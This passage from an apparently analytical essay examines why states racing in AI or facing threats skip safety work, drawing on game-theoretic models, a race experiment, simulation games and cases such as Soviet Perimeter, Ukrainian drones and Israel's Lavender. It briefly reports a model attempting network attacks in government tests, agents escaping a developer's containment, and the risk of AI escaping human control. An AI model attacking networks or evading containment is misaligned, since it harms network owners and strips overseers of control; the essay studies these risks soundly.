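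3. If it would still skip the work, would it change its mind if the delay and lost performance disappeared? If so, it was unwilling to pay the safety tax. If not, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a government that does not believe in the risk.

A government's response to an offer of help can show whether it lacks testers or is cutting corners. Suppose it has put an untested AI agent in charge of a port, and an ally offers a free team of testers who need three months. If the government accepts and takes the agent offline in the meantime, the problem was a lack of testers. If it refuses because a rival's port would win its customers during those months, it is cutting corners. Real cases are usually harder to interpret, since a government may refuse foreign testers for fear of spying. Its budget is another clue. A state that keeps hiring engineers to improve its models while its safety team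 stays empty is probably not just short of money.

### States that use other countries' models

Most states will never build a frontier model, so they do not have to decide how safely to build one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that each frontier model of late 2027 will cost one to three billion dollars. CNAS counts 184 state-backed AI projects in 67 countries, but outside the biggest spenders a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most nations. These states cannot win the race to the frontier by skipping safety work, so the race gives them little reason to skip it.

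Less capable states can still use frontier models made elsewhere. The developer of a closed model usually keeps it on servers it controls and sells access. Buyers normally get the developer's safeguards with the service, but they can also lose access. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards that foreign governments had no part in choosing.

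An open-weight model avoids that risk because its developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Of the 25 state-backed model projects whose starting point CNAS could identify, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. A state that adapts such a model can keep the original safeguards, add its own or train them out, but it also inherits the model's faults. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous.

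Open weights also weaken the link between a state's ability to develop AI and the safeguards it should adopt. In ten attempts at the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. A state that could never have built Kimi K3 can still give it control of a government network. That state should then take roughly the same precautions as China should for the same use, however little AI research it does itself.

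Some of those precautions are within its reach. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. A ministry can restrict which networks an AI agent may enter, record what it does and require an official to approve important actions. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July 2026 suggests that this takes care as well as money. Containment cannot reveal every fault that the developer trained into a model, so the ministry would still depend partly on that developer's honesty and skill.

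Armies can also import AI. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) that high upfront costs keep smaller states from building their own national models, but these states can now license commercial ones because companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their bans on military use. Ukraine, for example, used software from the American company Palantir to combine satellite images with secret intelligence during the liberation of Kherson.

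Imported software can also spread quickly within a country's armed forces. After the United Arab Emirates bought drones from Turkey and China, its state arms company, EDGE Group, applied their algorithms to ground robots, patrol boats and air defences, according to Cai and Zhang. They see this as a cheap way for a smaller state to gain military power. But reusing an algorithm this way can easily lose the benefit of earlier tests, because one that recognises vehicles reliably from the air may not recognise boats reliably at sea.

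States that aren't competing to build the most advanced AI may still race to put AI into service. Cai and Zhang describe Pakistan adapting imported military AI and India buying from several suppliers. If each feared the other would field a new system first, both could cut their trials short, even though neither was trying to overtake the United States or China.

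## When falling behind makes a state cut corners

A state is most tempted to cut corners on safety when it is close behind a rival whose victory it fears. How close it has to be and how much it has to fear that victory depend on the risk of disaster.

### A single choice

Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, but could deploy an unfinished system now. As before, winning is worth 0, losing −e and a shared disaster −1, where e is the laggard's enmity towards the leader. Deploying the system causes a disaster with probability d and brings victory with probability w. Otherwise, the laggard still loses.

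On average, hurrying is worth −d − (1 − d − w)e. This is better than −e when

e(d + w) > d

If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and the chance of winning is 20 per cent, the laggard does better by hurrying when its enmity is above one third. If the chance of winning is only 2 per cent, its enmity has to be above about 0.83. The same government could therefore hurry when it is close behind but not when it is far behind, even if the risk of disaster is the same.

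Rearranging the rule gives w·e > d(1 − e). The left side is what the laggard gains when a victory replaces a defeat, and the right side is what it loses when a disaster replaces a defeat. That loss is small when enmity is high, because the defeat would have been nearly as bad as the disaster. When enmity is close to 1, as for a state that fears for its survival, almost any chance of winning is enough to make it cut corners.

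The rule also shows how much risk a laggard would accept. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, it would accept a risk of disaster of up to 5 per cent at an enmity of 0.2, and up to 20 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. By this arithmetic, moderate enmity would be enough for them to do so.

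Most laggards have some chance of winning even if they wait. If this one had a 10 per cent chance of winning safely by waiting, the threshold in the first example would rise from a third to a half. The calculation also treats the whole race as one decision and leaves out what the leader does. It simplifies the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which follows both states over time.

### Three levels of knowledge

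Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states, each with a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3, about a new technology. The race is a series of periods, each of which runs as follows.

1. Each state sees its own level of knowledge and its rival's.
2. Both states decide at the same time whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version to use. A state at level 1 can use only a level 1 version, while a state at level 2 can choose between a level 1 and a level 2 version.
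3. The state with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win, and if the versions are equally powerful, chance decides who goes first. An attempt can bring victory, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If it achieves nothing, the other state gets its turn.
4. If the race is still open, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level before the next period.

More powerful versions are more likely to win. A version's danger depends on how well its user understands it. In the model, a state runs the full risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a smaller, partial risk if it holds back by one level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its system always works and never causes a disaster.

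A system with the same performance can therefore be much more dangerous in one state's hands than in another's. If the level 1 version is a small swarm of autonomous drones, for example, the laggard has only just learned to build one and doesn't know how it might go wrong. The leader could build a bigger swarm, but it could also field a small one whose faults it has already found.

The payoffs are the same as in the single choice. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. Waiting carries no direct penalty, but the rival may win in the meantime.

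Whether the laggard gambles depends on its enmity and on what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance, the chance that a level 1 version ends the race, by victory or by disaster, when its user gets a turn. This is the same as d + w in the single choice, so under the simple rule the laggard hurries when enmity × low-tech performance is greater than the full risk.

If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −e/2, where e is enmity. If one of them tries the level 1 version now, it runs only the partial risk, and if nothing happens the two are still tied. Trying is worthwhile when enmity × low-tech performance is greater than twice the partial risk.

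Proposition 2 of the paper combines these cases by comparing the product of enmity and low-tech performance with two thresholds. The lower threshold is twice the partial risk. The laggard gambles when the product exceeds the higher threshold, τ.

| Enmity × low-tech performance | Laggard at level 1 | Two states tied at level 2 | More dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to twice the partial risk | Waits | Both wait for level 3 | Neither: no risk of disaster |
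| Between twice the partial risk and τ | Waits | Both use the weaker, safer version | The tie |
| Above τ | Deploys the best version it has | Both use the weaker, safer version | The gap |

One of their charts uses a full risk of 11 per cent and a partial risk of 1 per cent, so the lower threshold is 0.02. Suppose a level 1 version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster in the laggard's hands and a 3 per cent chance of winning, which makes low-tech performance 0.14. Multiplying this by an enmity of 0.1 gives 0.014, and nobody takes any risk. If enmity is 0.5, the product is 0.07, so tied states use the safer version, but by the simple rule a laggard still doesn't gamble. If enmity is 0.9, the product is 0.126, and the laggard accepts an 11 per cent risk of disaster for a 3 per cent chance of victory. The simple rule only approximates τ, which also depends on the leader's behaviour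 and the laggard's chance of catching up.

A state that is behind will cut corners on safety only if it strongly minds losing to the leader and its technology has a reasonable chance of working. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to meet the second condition, so its choice would depend largely on how bad it thinks an American victory would be.

Stafford and colleagues prove the proposition for cases in which the partial risk is low, the full risk is moderate, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly, and their calculations give similar results for many other values. The researchers assume that the rivals settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon. Real rivals may not find it, so the model describes something close to the best case.

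### Why a tie can be safer than a gap

A hostile laggard has less reason to cut corners once it catches up with its rival, even though a close race might seem the most dangerous situation. It no longer has to rely on a technology it barely understands. In the example, it can get the same performance with a 1 per cent risk of disaster on each attempt instead of 11 per cent. It also has a better chance of reaching level 3 first, which gives it a reason to wait.

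Catching up has the opposite effect on a state that was content to wait. Such a state poses no risk while it is behind, but it starts to compete once it is level with the leader. A rival closing the gap could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on how it behaved while it was behind.

Stafford and colleagues warn against reading this result too broadly, as a reason for other countries to help a reckless laggard catch up or to help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, doing so never makes a disaster more likely and often makes one less likely.

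The pattern also appears when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, and when there are more than two states. With three states and intermediate values of enmity and low-tech performance, having two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader.

The model leaves out effort by assuming that knowledge grows at a fixed rate and that neither state can spend more to speed it up or drop out to save money. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if a leader could end the race by getting far enough ahead, states would cut the most corners just before the laggard gave up. They did not model this, but if they are right, the race would be especially dangerous when the laggard sees that it is about to lose its last chance.

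### Laggards that give up

Economists have long studied laggards that give up, mostly in races between companies for patents. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) traces the idea to models from the 1980s in which firms watch and respond to each other's progress. A firm that is behind may stop trying because it expects that any extra spending will only make the leader spend more. In much of that work, the harm is the money that losing firms waste on research. If the technology could cause a disaster, a laggard that gave up would also make the world safer.

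Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state may give up the race if it discovers it is far behind, which lowers the risk. A leader that hides the size of its lead in its public reports could therefore keep a laggard racing when it would otherwise have stopped. A state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into capability and too little into safety. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, and states that learn they are close may compete harder.

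A lagging state's haste may also do less harm than the argument about weaker states assumes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology while knowledge of how to make it safe grows at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm's technology has moved beyond that knowledge. If safety knowledge can handle a capability of 10, and the leader is at 12 and the follower at 8, then all the risk comes from the leader, and the follower could advance as far as 12 without adding to it.

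In one stable pattern of behaviour in this model, the follower always races, while the leader goes a certain distance past the safe level and then pauses. The follower's speed does no direct harm, but it affects how long the leader is willing to wait. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

The two models differ on laggards because they cover different dangers. If the danger is that the world's most capable AI will escape human control, the leader will probably face it first, and a laggard that reaches the same capability later can draw on more safety research. But a laggard's faulty weapon can start a war by firing during a crisis, even if it is years behind the best. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms benefit equally from safety knowledge. A laggard that cannot get that knowledge, or does not use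 it, could cause a disaster with technology that the leader handles safely.

### An experiment on falling behind

Models show what a calculating state would do, but people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants recruited online raced in pairs for money, each playing a company competing for technological supremacy.

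In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, with 2.4 if the other player chose Safe and 2 if they chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

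The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

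Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data, and the results did not support them. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent to be more careful than those facing 60 per cent, but from the second round on, the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, 56.4 and 55.8 per cent of the time. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. The 10 per cent group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time.

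The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with a player's lead in steps. In the fullest version, the coefficient on lead was −0.296 when both players had just chosen Safe, so a player one step further behind had about 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 57 per cent of the time.

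This result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. When Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and the p-value rose to 0.113. In simpler versions that ignored how position and past choices interact, the coefficient was slightly positive, at 0.065 or 0.106, which would mean that players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe. Neither of these figures was significant.

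The interaction matters because the effect of position seems to reverse for players who had just taken a risk. The interaction's coefficient was +0.466 (p = 0.011). Adding the coefficients gives these estimates for one extra step of lead.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in log-odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Only the opponent chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
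| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

At best, then, falling behind made people less careful only if they had chosen Safe in the round before. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor of a player's choice. When the two had been level or nearly so and the player had chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 83 per cent.

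The design makes the effect of position hard to isolate. Nobody started behind, and every Unsafe choice gained half a step more than a Safe one, so the player who was behind had always chosen Unsafe less often. Players inclined to take risks got ahead and may have kept taking them, which could hide a real tendency for players to take more risks when they fall behind. A state, by contrast, can fall behind for reasons unrelated to caution, such as a shortage of chips.

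However, the experiment gave laggards a stronger reason to gamble than they have in Stafford and colleagues' model. Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without risking one. By contrast, a state that causes a shared disaster suffers from it whether or not it was going to win.

### Contests and simulation games

Older research on contests gives more general support to the idea that people gamble when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han review experiments in which participants competed for prizes. People often took more risk when they were unlikely to win, when risk-taking improved their performance relative to others, or when the winner took most of the reward. But the effect varied with the rules, people's standing in the contest, and whether they had won or lost before. Few of these experiments used a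 repeated race in which risky moves both speed a player up and build up danger.

Simulation games come closer to the politics of AI, though they lack most of the control of an experiment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies trying to develop very powerful AI. The sessions ran from 2020 to 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Afterwards, an independent interviewer questioned the three senior facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

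Teams playing companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in private. This supports the idea that races lead to corner-cutting, but the facilitators did not report that trailing teams cut corners more than leading teams.

Losing teams also had choices that the models leave out. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Stealing a rival's model or algorithms was even more common, and was one of the most frequent events across all the games.

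Theft could make a laggard more dangerous than its own research would. A state that copies a leader's AI system gets its abilities at once, but may not get the leader's understanding of how the system fails. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, the thief could deploy a level 2 system with level 1 knowledge, which their model does not allow. If it also stole the safety research, it would be more like a laggard that had caught up.

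These results come from the facilitators' memories and judgement, not from a count of what every team did. The game is also partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks. It puts them in a race from the start, so it cannot show how often governments would choose to race if they were not already in one.

### From players to states

A participant in the online experiment had two minutes to make each decision, no advisers, and a few pounds at stake. A government can spend months on a decision, and dozens of officials may have the chance to object. The extra time and scrutiny could prevent impulsive gambles. But leaders who expect to lose office after a defeat may care more about winning than their country does, which could make them more likely to gamble.

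Players in Intelligence Rising knew more about AI policy and had longer to think, but they were still guessing how governments would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Players were probably no better at imagining the Chinese leadership. The facilitators' impression that China was generally more consistent about reducing risk may therefore reflect the players' assumptions more than how China would actually behave.

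The structure of the choice carries over best from players to states. A race can make risky moves attractive to people who do not otherwise enjoy risk, as the failed prediction about risk preferences suggests. But a real state's decision to gamble or wait can depend on small changes in its beliefs, which neither experiments nor games can measure. These include how bad Beijing thinks it would be to come second, and what chance of success its officials believe a rushed system would have.

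### What else a laggard can do

A laggard may be able to trade restraint for help instead of cutting corners or accepting defeat. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without anyone to enforce it, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

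A state that is behind can also let the leader go first and learn from its mistakes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) divides the competition into a sprint and a marathon, a distinction he takes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The sprint is the race to develop advanced AI, and the marathon is the many years afterwards in which countries put AI to use and benefit from it.

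Accidents, misuse and social disruption will use up some of those benefits. Jackson argues that the eventual winner will be the country with the most left over, which need not be the country that gets AI first. In his example, a country that gets AI later but loses 5 per cent less to AI accidents and disruption eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

How long the runner-up takes to draw level depends on how costly AI turns out to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, the winner starts two years earlier, and the runner-up's costs are 5 per cent lower. If the winner's costs are 90 a year, it gains 10 a year while the runner-up gains 14.5, and the runner-up draws level about six and a half years after the winner began. If the winner's costs are only 50, this takes 42 years. If they are 102, the winner loses 2 a year while the runner-up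 gains 3.1, so the runner-up is better off from the beginning.

Good risk management is therefore a strong strategy for a lagging state only if AI causes a great deal of damage. A lagging state can also see which uses of AI go wrong elsewhere, adopt the technology once it is more mature, and avoid the cost of racing to develop it. American investment in advanced AI has already reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But waiting does not protect a lagging state from every harm, because failures in the leader's systems may spread across borders before it has gained anything from AI.

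The main weakness of this strategy is that the race may not be a long one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the winner's ability to turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key issue, and notes that fear of this could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. A country that could use its AI to disarm its rivals, or stop them from building their own, would not have to worry about which country managed accidents better ten years later. Jackson, however, expects any monopoly to be temporary, since others will have strong incentives to get the technology.

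A government that agreed with him would have less reason to hurry, because it would no longer believe that losing the sprint meant losing everything. In the first example of the single choice, a laggard hurries if its enmity is above one third. If its leaders decided they could recover from second place and their enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.3, they would wait, even if the technology's risk and their chance of winning stayed the same.

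The two leading powers do not yet present their strategies this way. Jackson finds that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 ties national advantage mainly to rapid development and deployment. China's current five-year plan and its AI+ programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy, both call for systems to manage AI risks, but neither presents those systems as a way to gain an advantage.

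## Why a serious security threat can lead a state to skip safety

A state that fears attack may have reason to skip safety work even if it has no hope of leading in AI. Ukraine, for example, needs drones now that can hit Russian vehicles, even though it isn't trying to build a better general model than the United States. Such a state may hurry because it fears defeat, must fight soon, or has few other weapons, and each of these pressures affects safety differently.

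### Fear of conquest

Under the rule for a single choice, a laggard accepts more risk of disaster the closer its enmity is to 1. A government that expects defeat to end its country's independence or bring mass killings may have an enmity very close to 1.

At an enmity of 1, the state will accept any risk of disaster to use an untested system that improves its chance of winning, which for a threatened state may simply mean surviving.

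Even then, a state with an enmity of 1 rejects an untested system so unreliable that it lowers the chance of winning from 30 to 25 per cent. Such a state picks whatever gives it the best odds of victory, so it does the safety work that improves those odds and skips the rest.

If enmity is above 1, the state would rather see everyone suffer a disaster than lose, so risk becomes attractive. With an enmity of 1.2, the unreliable system's lower chance of winning reduces the state's expected payoff by 0.06 (0.05 × 1.2), but each disaster that replaces a defeat raises its payoff by 0.2. The state would therefore use the system after all if the risk of disaster was above 30 per cent. Making the system safer could then discourage the state from using it.

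Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but leave it out of their model. They find that danger can rise steeply as enmity increases towards 1. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity, n is the number of teams, and μ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With two teams and a μ of 1, both are completely safe when enmity is 0.5. When enmity is 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

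Nobody can measure a government's enmity, and leaders have reasons to exaggerate it. The first nuclear test shows how hard it is to tell whether fear of an enemy led a state to take a risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry lasted until the Trinity test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build and use the bomb partly to American fear of a German one. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so that fear cannot explain why the test went ahead.

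### War expected soon

Safety work can be worthless to a state, even one that could tolerate defeat, if war is likely to start before the work is finished. Suppose that a safer version of a weapon will be ready in 12 months, and that there is a 2 per cent chance each month that war breaks out. The safer version then has about a 78 per cent chance of arriving before the war. If the monthly chance of war is 20 per cent, this falls to about 7 per cent, so the safer version will almost certainly arrive too late for the first battles.

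Geist and Lohn, two researchers whom Stafford and colleagues quote, expect the riskiest time to be the "break-in period" just after AI makes something new possible, when users still misunderstand it. A secure state can spend that period testing the new system, but a state that must fight soon will have to use it in combat.

The argument applies to strong states as well as weak ones, but only to safety work that takes longer than the time available. A state that expects an invasion next month can still spend a day checking that a drone recognises its own army's vehicles. It can also fix some faults after deployment. Engineers can update a drone's software every week, but if a system that launches nuclear missiles fails, they may not get a chance to fix it.

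Urgency also becomes a weaker excuse for skipping safety tests the longer a war lasts. By 2026 the full-scale war in Ukraine had lasted more than four years, long enough to complete several six-month test programmes in a row, but a government that only ever plans a month ahead may never start one.

### Too few other weapons

A militarily weak state may adopt an unreliable weapon because it has nothing better. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the benefit of switching to a new weapon its "adoption advantage". To be worth adopting, an autonomous weapon must do the job as well as existing weapons or people, cost less, and be easy enough to develop and use.

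An army with plenty of artillery and long-range missiles has little need for a fragile homemade drone that picks its own targets, but the same drone could be a large improvement for an army without them. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that weaker militaries and armed groups have a lower bar for adopting autonomous weapons. They also note that established defence companies typically test these weapons rigorously, while those made from hobby drones and free software get less testing.

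The paper's main example of a small state using relatively untested technology is Azerbaijan. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, it sent armed drones and loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target) ahead of its troops. This is poor evidence about threatened states, because Azerbaijan was richer than its opponent, Armenia, and was trying to retake territory. It shows that a small state may accept new weapons to pursue an opportunity, without being desperate.

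A weak state may want autonomous weapons more than a strong one does but gain less from them. O'Neill and colleagues think small states probably cannot gather enough data to train a weapon for every target it might meet, except in very narrow settings. Smoke or camouflage can also hide a target from the weapon's cameras.

### Russia's nuclear automation

A nuclear state relies on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy strikes first. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that the less a state trusts this ability, the more risk it will accept from automation. A state that expects to lose its headquarters in the first minutes of a war may want missiles that can fire without orders from there.

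The Soviet Union reportedly built such a system, called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, the military would switch it on during a crisis, and it would then work in four steps.

1. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff, the military's high command.
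3. It waits for an order to stop, for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour.
4. If no order comes, it passes the authority to launch to local commanders and fires rockets that transmit the launch order.

Perimeter removed the need for national leaders to decide on retaliation at the time of an attack. It kept other safeguards, including the human decision to switch it on, the waiting period and, by most accounts, the officers who would carry out the launch. Accounts of the system conflict, and the Soviet Union may never have fully deployed it. It is not known to have caused an accidental launch, but this is weak evidence that it was safe, because the war it was built for never happened.

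Perimeter might even have prevented some mistakes. Leaders who are sure that their country can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch at the first warning, which could be false. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported with the "highest" confidence that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction, a human check that would not have existed if warnings had triggered launches automatically.

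Poseidon goes further in removing people. It is a nuclear-armed underwater drone, more like a torpedo than a submarine, and could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. President Vladimir Putin described the project in 2018, and in October 2025 he said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its nuclear reactor. The main safeguard it lacks is a crew that could notice a fault or question an order, and radio contact is difficult under water. Russia has published too little to show how autonomous the weapon would be or how reliably it works.

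In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons as a logical result of its perceived weakness in conventional forces. He expects other vulnerable nuclear states, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation relatively tempting too. The United States, which is more confident in its ability to retaliate, decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber.

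The contrast between the United States and Russia fits the theory, but their very different political systems could also explain it. China fits less well, because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, yet in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Such a promise is easy to make in peacetime and hard to verify, but it suggests that a smaller arsenal does not always lead a state to embrace automation.

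There have also been calls for nuclear automation in the United States. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the country might need an automated response system based on AI "to maintain the deterrent value" of its forces. Their reasoning resembles that of an insecure state, even though the United States has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world. The pressure to automate depends on how safe a government believes its forces to be.

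### Drones in Ukraine

When war began in the Donbas in 2014, Ukraine's army was in very poor condition, and soldiers and volunteers started attaching weapons to hobby drones. Civilians also developed GIS Arta, which logs a target and chooses the artillery best placed to hit it, and the gun crew may fire without seeing the target.

The Ukrainian company Saker later built software that recognises armoured vehicles. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it works partly because its task is so narrow. Both armies use many of the same tanks, and the software cannot reliably identify which side a tank belongs to, so a human operator directs the drone to the right area. The operator is therefore the safeguard against attacking friendly tanks. If an operator sent the drone to the wrong place, the software might help it destroy a Ukrainian tank.

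Radio jamming then gave Ukraine a strong reason to automate the last part of a drone's flight, although people still chose the targets. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones could then do the work of eight or nine.

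A gain of that size would tempt any army, whatever its attitude to risk. Suppose that six months of extra testing would prevent one wrong hit in every hundred. An army that waited would use several times as many drones per target during those months, and its operators would have to stay within range of the enemy for longer. Automation can also save an army's own soldiers, so not every early deployment is careless.

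Russia faces the same jamming and has also turned to autonomous drones, one of which killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Russia has the larger army and started the war, so fear of conquest cannot explain every autonomous weapon used in it. Both armies have an immediate use for drones that fly without a radio link, which fits the argument about time better than the argument about weakness. Neither side publishes how often its autonomous drones hit the wrong target, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker army has been less careful.

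### Target selection in Israel

Israel is under threat but not militarily weak. Before the Gaza war, some of its weapons makers were moving towards more human control. The older Harpy loitering munition attacks any radar that matches its list of targets. The same company's later Harop flies to an area by itself but requires human control throughout. Elbit, another Israeli company, says an operator must approve attacks by its small Lanius drone.

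After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army began choosing targets much faster. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. The officers described a system, also called Lavender, that marked people as suspected militants, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The army approved the system for wide use about two weeks into the war, after checking a few hundred of its choices and finding about 90 per cent correct.

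These officers said that a person often spent only about 20 seconds on each case before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

*As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (Associated Press, 2025) describes a different sort of mistake. It quotes an intelligence officer who found a file that seemed to incriminate about 1,000 people but was actually a list of school pupils taking exams. The officer noticed the error, which shows that a slower human check can catch such mistakes.

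If the accounts are accurate, the Israeli army gave up careful review, the safeguard that would have taken the most time, within weeks of an attack. Israel had strong forces, advanced technology and many experts, so a shortage of weapons or skill cannot explain the decision. Fear of conquest is not a good explanation either, since Hamas could kill many Israelis but could not have conquered the country.

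Urgency is a better explanation, but it may not be the only one. Abraham's sources also said that the army allowed strikes on junior militants even when it expected them to kill 15 or 20 civilians. An army with that policy might have reviewed targets quickly even with more time, because it cared less about the people a mistake would kill. Threat and anger can both have that effect, and the evidence does not distinguish between them.

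### Safety devices in new nuclear arsenals

Long before AI weapons existed, political scientists argued over how threatened states handle dangerous technology. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a book written as a debate, Kenneth Waltz expected new nuclear states to take good care of their weapons. He reasoned that such a state can guard a few warheads more easily than a superpower can guard thousands, and that it knows an accidental launch could lead to its own destruction. He added that the older nuclear powers had kept control of their weapons even when their forces were crude and their relations were at their worst.

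Scott Sagan answered that military organisations have their own habits and interests, and they decide how a state's weapons are handled day to day. A commander whose job is to be ready may resist a device that could delay a launch. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from questioning the design. He pointed to the Iraqi bomb project that United Nations inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The design packed in so much uranium that one inspector said he would not want to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk.

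Iraq never finished that bomb, so we know the design was dangerous but not what Iraq would have deployed. Iraq may also have lacked the skill to make a safer one. A state can be both threatened and unable to do the safety work, and help with the design would solve only the lack of ability.

Sagan had earlier described an "always/never" dilemma for nuclear forces, which must always be able to launch when ordered but never launch by accident or without authority. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from launching or exploding until its operator enters a secret code. The lock makes an accidental or unauthorized launch less likely, but the weapon may be useless if an enemy destroys the headquarters that holds the codes. The more a state fears a surprise attack, the more this drawback matters to it.

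A serious threat can lead even the strongest state to give up some safety. President Dwight Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his approval, in case communications failed. Stafford and colleagues note that he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". The United States was richer and more technologically advanced than the Soviet Union, but its troops in Europe might have had very little time to respond to an attack.

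Waltz has the simpler evidence on outcomes, since no state is known to have set off a nuclear explosion by accident. But few states have had nuclear weapons, and a rare disaster might not happen for decades even if the yearly risk is too high. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) also documents many accidents and false alarms in the arsenal of the United States, which had more money for safety than any new nuclear state.

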